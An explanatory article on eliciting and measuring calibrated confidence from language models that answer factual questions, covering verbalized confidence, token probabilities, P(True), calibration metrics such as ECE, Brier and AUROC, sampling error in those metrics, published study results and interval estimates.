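# Eliciting calibrated uncertainty from language models that answer factual questions

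## What it means for a model to be uncertain about an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A grader can mark the answer right or wrong by checking it against a reference. Someone relying on the answer usually has no reference and wants to know how likely it is to be right. Confidence elicitation is the study of how to estimate that probability, or at least get a score that rises and falls with it, by prompting the model and running computations on its replies. The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence.

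Confidence numbers can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. They discriminate if right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but does not discriminate at all between rainy and dry days.

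### Three quantities under one name

"The probability that the model is correct" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

It can mean how often the model gets this particular question right. Since the model draws its tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the long-run share of correct ones the model's expected accuracy on the question:

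$$\mu(x)=\Pr_{\hat y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\hat y \text{ is correct for } x\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ is the model and $\hat y$ is one sampled answer. If 700 of 1,000 runs end in a correct answer, $\mu$ is about 0.7. $\mu$ depends on the settings as well as the network. For example, temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. As it approaches zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time, and $\mu$ moves to 0 or 1 even though the network is unchanged.

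The phrase can also describe a group of questions, such as all those the model answers with a confidence of 0.7. The share of these answers that are right is $\Pr(Z=1\mid C=0.7)$, where $C$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the confidence depends only on the question, this share is the average of $\mu$ over the group. A score that equals $\mu$ on every question is therefore calibrated, but a score can be calibrated without equaling $\mu$ on any question. For example, ten questions at 0.7 might be seven that the model always gets right and three that it always gets wrong.

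Finally, "uncertain" can refer to a state inside the model that its report is supposed to express. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean that it literally has a credence, or degree of belief. They find it plausible, though unproven, that language models have credences, but are more sceptical about the measurements. A reported number is a random draw, so one run may produce 75% and the next 85%. Repeating the request and looking at the spread helps somewhat, but the spread also depends on temperature and the sampling rule. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 distorts the results least. Even then, they say, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the frequencies reliably reflect a credence.

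In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions, and intervened on its activations (the numbers that pass between layers). The most informative activations were at the line break straight after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When the researchers copied these activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in reported confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. Reported confidence therefore seems to reflect an internal state that forms before the model processes the request for a rating and is mostly something other than token probability.

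The internal state behind a model's reported confidence may not track its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to three small open models. A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. One probe predicted the share of correct answers over 50 samples, in effect $\mu$, and in Qwen2.5-7B its output correlated with that share at 0.80. Another predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes read nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity below 0.04), and Miao and Ungar conclude that the network carries a good estimate of its own accuracy that isn't used in its report. The near-perpendicular directions alone don't establish this, because perpendicular probes can still give correlated outputs when the activations they read vary together. But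 they are a good reason not to treat the internal state behind a report as a stand-in for expected accuracy.

One graded answer reveals little about $\mu$, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, just as one toss reveals little about a coin's bias. Yang and colleagues found values of $\mu$ across the whole range from 0 to 1, both for questions on which one sampled answer was wrong and for questions on which it was right. They also predicted whether a model would solve each problem of a mathematics benchmark within $k$ attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the mean squared error of predictions based on one graded answer per problem rose from 0.054 at one attempt to 0.154 at 64, while the error of a probe trained to estimate $\mu$ fell from 0.047 to 0.013. A model with $\mu=0.1$ will probably get its first answer wrong but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts ($1-0.9^{64}\approx0.999$).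 A forecast that takes that first wrong answer to mean $\mu=0$ gives the model no chance of success, however many attempts it has.

Marking one answer right or wrong gives only one data point for estimating how often the model is right across a group of answers. It provides even less evidence about the model's internal state, since a lucky guess and a well-founded answer get the same mark.

### The probability of the words and the probability of the fact

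The model computes token probabilities anyway, so why not use those? The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

One problem with using the probability of a whole sentence as a measure of confidence is that it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. In Keeling and Street's example, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to about 0.000014, which is not an estimate of whether the sentence is true. Researchers correct for length in several ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists four versions in use: a single-token probability, the full sequence likelihood, a length-normalized likelihood, and an inverse perplexity (the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.8 in the example). It also reports that whether token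 probabilities or stated confidence look better can depend on the metric, even for the same answers.

A deeper problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and gives probability 0.40 to "Fincher", 0.35 to "David Fincher" and 0.15 to "It was David Fincher". No single string gets more than 0.40, though the model would name Fincher 90% of the time. Keeling and Street consider combining equivalent answers to a yes-or-no question by dividing the total probability of "Yes" and its synonyms by the total for "Yes", "No" and all their synonyms. They object that tokens such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to place them on the same scale. The wording of the question matters too, since "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce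 different probabilities, and there is no reason to treat either wording as the correct one.

Even a perfect sum over wordings would only give the probability that the model produces a certain claim, not the probability that the claim is true. If a misconception is widespread in the training text, a model may produce it 95% of the time. Being calibrated about the next token is different from being calibrated about the truth. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of facts, a model that is calibrated as a predictor of text must give some probability to false statements.

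Token probabilities are still useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, although their values can't be read as probabilities of truth. In the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the model's stated confidence did (0.75 against 0.71 on AUROC, a ranking measure defined below, where 0.5 is chance).

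Most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues note. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) make a similar complaint about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which users could access only through an API. A likely reason is that token probabilities carry much more information about a model than its text does, and would make it cheaper for a competitor to train an imitation. This lack of access explains why so much of the research uses only what the model writes.

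### Not knowing, and having several right answers

Just as one fact can have several wordings, one question can have several correct answers, and this is harder to deal with.

A model asked ten times to name a moon of Jupiter might answer Io three times, Europa three times, Ganymede twice and Callisto twice. All ten answers are right, so $\mu=1$. The model might also give four different years, in the same proportions, when asked for the year of an obscure treaty. At most one year is right, so $\mu$ is at most 0.3. Any confidence score computed only from the answer frequencies, such as the share of the most frequent answer (0.3 in both cases), will be the same for the two questions.

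Researchers often call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove aleatoric. Uncertainty about which of Jupiter's moons to name is aleatoric, because a model with complete knowledge of Jupiter could still vary its answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested models on such questions. As the number of correct answers grew, the models became more accurate but their estimated confidence fell. The effect was stronger for larger models (around 70 billion parameters), which tend to alternate among a wider set of correct answers, so their broader knowledge made them look less reliable. Methods that did best on single-answer questions performed poorly on a realistic mixture of questions.

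Questions that are unclear, rather than open, cause a related problem. "Who won the World Cup?" has a different answer for each sport and year. If the answer key lists only one, the grader will mark other acceptable answers wrong. This distorts both the measured accuracy and the confidence score, and no elicitation method can correct the error afterwards.

### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

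Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for $N$ answers in all. Perfect calibration means that $\Pr(Z=1\mid C=c)=c$ for every value $c$ that occurs. The usual measure of departure from it is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the average of $|\Pr(Z=1\mid C)-C|$ over the distribution of confidence. Nobody can observe that conditional probability directly. In practice researchers sort the answers into $m$ bins of similar confidence and compare accuracy with mean confidence in each:

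$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{m}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination only. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With $N_+$ right and $N_-$ wrong answers,

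$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

Shrivastava and colleagues prefer a measure closer to how one would use the scores. Let $A(q)$ be the accuracy on the fraction $q$ of answers with the highest confidence, so that $A(1)$ is the ordinary accuracy and $A(0.5)$ is the accuracy when the system withholds the less confident half. The area under this selective accuracy curve is

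$$\int_0^1 A(q)\,dq\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}A\!\left(\frac kN\right)$$

When many answers share the same confidence, their order is arbitrary. Shrivastava and colleagues break these ties by adding a little random noise to each score.

The table shows how much these measures can differ for a model that answers ten questions and gets six right. In the first row, the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, and in the second, 0.6. In the third, it assigns 0.98 to the six right answers and 0.92 to the four wrong ones.

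| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Area under selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 if right, 0.92 if wrong | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.89 |

Changing every score from 0.9 to 0.6 removes the whole calibration error ($|0.6-0.9|=0.3$) but doesn't help anyone find the four wrong answers. The third set of scores has the worst ECE in the table, yet a user could use it to discard exactly those four answers. Recalibration, which applies a mapping fitted on questions with known answers, could correct the level of the third set. It could also turn the first row into the second, but it could not raise the AUROC of either above 0.5, because all the answers in each row would still share the same score.

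The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The 0.33 in the first row is the sum of 0.09, the square of the gap between the confidence of 0.9 and the accuracy of 0.6, and 0.24, which is $0.6\times0.4$ and remains whenever all ten answers get the same confidence. Only discrimination can reduce the 0.24. The area under the selective accuracy curve also depends on overall accuracy. With six right out of ten, even a perfect ranking reaches only 0.89, so a comparison between two models on this measure partly reflects which of them answers more questions correctly.

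A similar split of the Brier score applies to a single question and brings back expected accuracy. If a score $s$ is fixed before the model samples its answer, then on average over the samples

$$\mathbb E\left[(s-Z)^2\right]=(s-\mu)^2+\mu(1-\mu)$$

Yang and colleagues use this identity to separate the error in estimating $\mu$ from the randomness of the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured the random part in a simulation. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a difficulty between 0 and 1, drew ten answers per question, and scored every answer with the true $\mu$ of its question. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC 0.83, but the Brier score was still 0.17, all of it from the $\mu(1-\mu)$ term. The AUROC reached 0.83 only because the scores separated easy questions from hard ones. All answers to a question received the same score, regardless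 of what they said, so the scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. A score can therefore have a high AUROC over a mixed set of questions without being any use for evaluating a particular answer.

### How sampling error affects the ECE

The example calculates ECE from ten answers, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. If the true accuracy is 0.6, the observed share of right answers among ten has a standard error of about 0.15, half the size of the calibration error the example is meant to show.

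Sampling noise inflates the expected calibration error (ECE). Each bin contributes an absolute value, so a bin whose accuracy is too high by chance and one whose accuracy is too low by chance both raise the total. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bins of equal width, each bin holds 20 answers, and its observed accuracy will typically differ from its true accuracy by several percentage points. The expected ECE is then roughly 0.07, although the true value is zero. More data reduces this error, but with 2,000 answers the expected ECE is still about 0.02.

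Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, examined this bias by simulation, using confidence distributions from image classifiers. With 200 samples and 15 equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model systematically got a large ECE. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones researchers hope to identify. For miscalibrated models, the estimate could be too high or too low. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and bins with equal numbers of samples worked better than equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues recommend either an estimator that subtracts the expected bias or one that uses the most bins for which accuracy still rises from bin to bin. *V-ECE* (2026) drops the bins and fits a classifier to predict correctness from the confidence scores, though an imperfect fit introduces its own bias.

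In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for verbalized confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. They computed confidence intervals for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Three of the models showed no significant miscalibration, although their ordinary ECEs with 20 bins were 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%. Even an ECE of 13.9% on so few questions is therefore not proof that a model is badly calibrated. The results also don't show that the three models are well calibrated, because an interval from 100 questions is too wide to exclude a moderate error. Sun and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap, the common way of putting error bars on such figures, gives intervals that are too narrow when the true calibration error is small.

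Samples of a few hundred questions are common. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, used 250 questions from each of their 14 datasets. With samples this small, a gap of two or three points of ECE between two elicitation methods may well be noise, and readers can't rule that out without an interval for the difference.

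## Asking the model for a single probability

Researchers use verbalized confidence as the baseline for more elaborate methods because it takes only one more line in the prompt, costs almost nothing and works with any model that returns text.

### Ways of asking

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested most of the common variants and published their prompts. In the one-reply version, they asked for the model's "best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1, and nothing else. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra" and "0.95". In the two-reply version, they asked only for the answer and requested the probability in a second message, so the model gave its answer before the probability was mentioned.

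Another variant asks for a phrase instead of a number. The model picks from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and the researcher converts the phrase into a probability. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions. The first took its values from a survey in which 123 people had put numbers on such phrases, so it reflects what a reader would take the phrase to mean. The second, a simple form of recalibration, used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. If answers marked "likely" were right 60% of the time on those questions, "likely" became 0.6.

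In the Top-K variant, the model gives $k$ different guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. If only one answer can be right and the guesses really differ, the probabilities must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\le 1$$

The probabilities of competing answers should sum to at most 1, so a model that gives its second guess 0.3 should give its first at most 0.7. The prompt doesn't enforce this limit. In the one-reply format that Tian and colleagues used, the model states its first probability right after its first guess, before it has written any alternatives. Any benefit to that probability must therefore come from the request for alternatives rather than from having already written them.

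P(True) uses token probabilities instead of a written number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from the model, showed it back as a "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They then looked at the probabilities of the two labels. If one ignores all other continuations, the score is

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}$$

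This avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings, because the verdict is always one of two labels, but it requires access to token probabilities. Tian and colleagues didn't have that access for the commercial models, so they estimated P(True) by asking the model repeatedly and counting the verdicts. With ten requests, the estimate can take only eleven values.

### Early results

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The models judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and a test of predicting a passage's last word. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped,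 mainly on tasks with short answers. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall.

The same models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. This suggests that they were better at comparing options than at judging whether any single option was right.

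Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, that is, to estimate the expected accuracy $\mu$. They first had the model write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and switched to an additional numerical output. After training on trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model separated new trivia questions it usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. On the last-word task, its AUROC was only 0.61.

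Most of these models had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which had all gone through RLHF. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, with the ECE first and the area under the selective accuracy curve second.

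| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 / 0.869 | 0.256 / 0.752 | 0.451 / 0.418 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 / 0.826 | 0.312 / 0.677 | 0.470 / 0.384 |
| Number in the same reply | 0.068 / 0.879 | 0.234 / 0.744 | 0.389 / 0.545 |
| Number in a separate reply | 0.131 / 0.855 | 0.340 / 0.677 | 0.431 / 0.483 |
| Top-K with four guesses | 0.054 / 0.896 | 0.065 / 0.763 | 0.203 / 0.455 |
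| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 / 0.884 | 0.166 / 0.703 | 0.306 / 0.503 |
| Phrase, fitted values | 0.058 / 0.878 | 0.064 / 0.674 | 0.125 / 0.492 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's conditional probabilities. By "conditional probabilities" they mean the shares in the first row, so they are comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples, not with token probabilities. With a stated number, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on TriviaQA but only from 0.219 to 0.201 on SciQ, and Claude 1's ECE on SciQ was worse (0.265 against 0.216). Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps, so comparing these values with those of other studies is risky.

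Top-K reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065, while the area under the selective accuracy curve hardly changed (0.744 to 0.763). On TruthfulQA, the ECE nearly halved, but the area under the curve fell. Top-K seems to have lowered the model's stated probabilities to a more realistic level without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't noticeably improve calibration on any of the three datasets.

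Results were worse on harder material. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B for an answer and a confidence on eight datasets, most of which required reasoning more than recall. The average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. None of the five prompts they compared, including Top-K, was consistently the best.

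One of their results shows how misleading a low ECE can be. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore 0.064, the same as its error rate.

### Recent models

Newer models are still overconfident on average, but they can be underconfident on easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where 58.6% of answers were right. On SciQ and on reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy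 effect. The researchers excluded replies they couldn't parse, 54 hedged replies such as "I'm not sure", and any question that at least one model failed to answer, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, in which the true probability is known. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers could compare each report with a probability and not just with a right-or-wrong mark. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. A straight line through these two points is roughly

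$$c\approx0.29+0.56\,\mu$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. Confidence rose by only about 56 points for every 100 points of actual probability, and the two agree at about 0.66.

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Michael and colleagues also regressed overconfidence on difficulty. The coefficient is close to 1 if a model's confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and close to 0 if it adjusts fully for difficulty. It was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

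*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger errors on algorithmically generated yes-or-no reasoning problems, which models were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and two Llama models overestimated their accuracy by between 20 and 60 percentage points. Their average confidence was similar, although their accuracy differed. Within each model, accuracy fell as confidence fell, but more steeply. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. Human participants who saw a model's answer became 4.2 points more overconfident. For those who also saw the model's stated confidence, the increase was 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

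*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of numerical confidence and verbal hedging on short factual questions. In one condition, models were asked to state their confidence as a number. In another, they were told to hedge in ordinary language when unsure, and a small model trained on human ratings of such sentences converted the hedges into scores. The table shows results on SimpleQA, a difficult set of about 4,000 factual questions.

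| Model | Number: ECE | Number: AUROC | Hedges: ECE | Hedges: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its hedges separated them well. A model that states poor probabilities may therefore still have usable information about its accuracy. Tao and colleagues left refusals out of the ECE but counted them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so a model gets credit in the AUROC for declining questions it can't answer. This treatment of refusals matters on SimpleQA. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models across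 families give high confidence to wrong answers there and almost always give near-zero confidence when they refuse, so the number adds little information beyond the refusal itself.

The evidence on P(True) in recent models is mixed. Tao and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.49 for gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, compared with 0.73 for the model's stated numbers. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B on NQ-Open, an easier set of factual questions, P(True) scored 0.73 and the stated number 0.57. P(True) also did well at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026).

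Some 2026 models give much more realistic numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an accuracy of 76.0%, an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant confidence of 0.76 would have a Brier score of $0.76\times0.24\approx0.18$, so the model's numbers carry information about individual answers. The improvement isn't universal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.086, but the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344, and its Brier score of 0.367 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have scored. A human tester had the lowest ECE in the benchmark.

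Results for a single model also vary with the questions. In three sets of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.025, 0.059 and 0.075, with AUROCs of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.67. *ConfidenceBench* reports an ECE of 0.096 for the same model. For Qwen3.5 397B, the ECE ranged from 0.087 to 0.316. A model's calibration on one set of questions therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold on another.

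### Why stated confidence is too high

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models state confidences in multiples of five because they imitate a similar pattern in the human writing they train on. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' stated confidences on LifeEval were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined. The rounding therefore happens when the model writes the number, which is consistent with it copying how people write percentages.

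That is evidence about the form of the numbers, not their level. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, human participants answered 66% of the problems correctly and estimated 70%, an overestimate of only 4 points. The models overestimated by at least 20 points, which is hard to explain if they merely reproduce a human bias. Imitation could still contribute, because people tend to write about subjects they know, so their published text may sound more confident than the answers of participants facing unfamiliar problems.

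A second suspect is RLHF, which rewards a model for producing the reply that people prefer and gives it no reason to match the frequencies of possible answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model's probabilities on their multiple-choice tests looked badly miscalibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them. For two options, this divides the log-odds by 2.5:

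$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{2.5}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.86. Tian and colleagues likewise found that the chat version of Llama 2 70B generally had worse-calibrated token probabilities than the base model. Both results concern token probabilities. Neither shows that RLHF inflates the number a model writes down, which would require asking the same model for stated confidence before and after the training. Michael and colleagues offer only a conjecture on this point, that people may prefer confident replies and so train models to sound confident.

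Grading may also play a part. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns $\mu$ points on average, and it pays to guess even when $\mu=0.01$. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ points, guessing pays only when

$$\mu>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 0.5 for $\lambda=1$. This explains why training towards such benchmarks would discourage refusals. It is a weaker explanation of inflated confidence, because the grading ignores the stated number and so rewards neither 99% nor 30%. Training can supply the missing incentive. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning aimed at stated confidence reduced the ECE on factual questions from 0.357 to 0.036. That shows overconfidence is correctable, but not what produced it.

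Sun and colleagues prefer another explanation: a model estimates its accuracy from the same training data that gave it the answer, so it can't detect what the data lack. By contrast, someone who knows little Roman history can recognise that they may get a question about a Roman emperor wrong. The explanation fits their finding that the models' bias grew as their confidence fell, but they didn't test it.

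Part of the problem may be purely statistical. If a model's confidence only loosely follows its accuracy, that confidence will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, however the model was trained. Michael and colleagues think this explains some of the average overconfidence in their data, because they included difficult questions. The same models would have appeared less overconfident on an easier set.

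### Why bunched scores limit discrimination

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on questions about Wikipedia tables, GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average and got 76.2% right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 88.9% and got 65.5% right. Their ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.234 and 0.235. Lowering every score by about 23 points would correct the average for both models. But GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.52 and Gemini's was 0.81, so only Gemini's corrected scores would help much in finding wrong answers.

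The limit follows from the definition of AUROC, which gives half a point whenever a right and a wrong answer share the same score. If $t$ is the share of such pairs that tie, then even a model that orders every other pair correctly has

$$\text{AUROC}\le(1-t)+\frac t2=1-\frac t2$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 760 right. It states 100% confidence for 722 of the right answers and 216 of the wrong ones, and 95% for the other 38 right and 24 wrong. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, about 86% of the pairs have tied confidence, which limits the AUROC to at most 0.57. The actual AUROC is 0.525. Recalibrating on these answers would replace 100% with 77% and 95% with 61%, each group's actual accuracy. This would remove the calibration error, but 216 of the 240 wrong answers would still share the highest score with most of the right ones. The Brier score would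 be 0.181, compared with 0.182 for assigning 76% to every answer.

Temperature scaling can't help with this, because it preserves the order of the scores and so leaves the AUROC unchanged (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, temperature scaling cut the ECE on factual questions to between 0.166 and 0.185, but between 53% and 69% of the wrong answers remained overconfident. A more flexible mapping can improve calibration more. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), one reduced the ECE of stated confidence on PopQA, another set of factual questions, from 0.618 to 0.029, though it also leaves tied answers tied.

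Rounding to multiples of five is a smaller problem than confidence that doesn't vary with the difficulty of the question, since rounding still leaves 21 possible values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its reports on LifeEval but had an ECE of only 0.040, because its confidence varied with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 rounded all of its reports and had an ECE of 0.267, with confidence that barely varied with difficulty.

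## Asking for an interval around a numerical answer

A right-or-wrong mark suits numerical answers badly. A model that dates a treaty of 1850 to 1851 gets the same mark as one that dates it to 1420. For dates, counts and magnitudes, researchers can instead ask for an interval estimate: a lower and an upper bound that the model says contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. They then measure coverage, the share of intervals that do contain it:

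$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[L_i\le y_i\le U_i]$$

Here $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the bounds for question $i$ and $y_i$ is the true value. For 90% intervals, coverage should be close to 0.9. If it is much lower, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. The bounds apply to the quantity itself, and asking a model for bounds on a probability is a different request.

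### From an interval to a probability of being correct

An interval implies a probability that the model's best guess is right, once someone has decided what counts as right and what shape the distribution has. Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1850, with a 90% interval from 1830 to 1870. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, so

$$\sigma=\frac{20}{1.645}\approx12.2\text{ years}$$

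and the chance that the true date lies within five years of 1850 is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{12.2}\right)-1\approx0.32$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that 1850 is exactly right is only about 3%.

The probability of being close to the true value depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the 90% is spread evenly over the forty years, the chance of being within five years falls to 22.5%. With a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it rises to 44%. For quantities that span many orders of magnitude, a normal distribution on the logarithm is usually more sensible. Under that distribution, a 90% interval from 1,000 to 100,000 centred on 10,000 implies a 38% chance of being within a factor of two.

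Any overconfidence in the interval carries over to the implied probability. If the model's 90% intervals cover the truth only 65% of the time and its errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation in the example is about 21 years, and the chance of being within five years is 18% instead of 32%.

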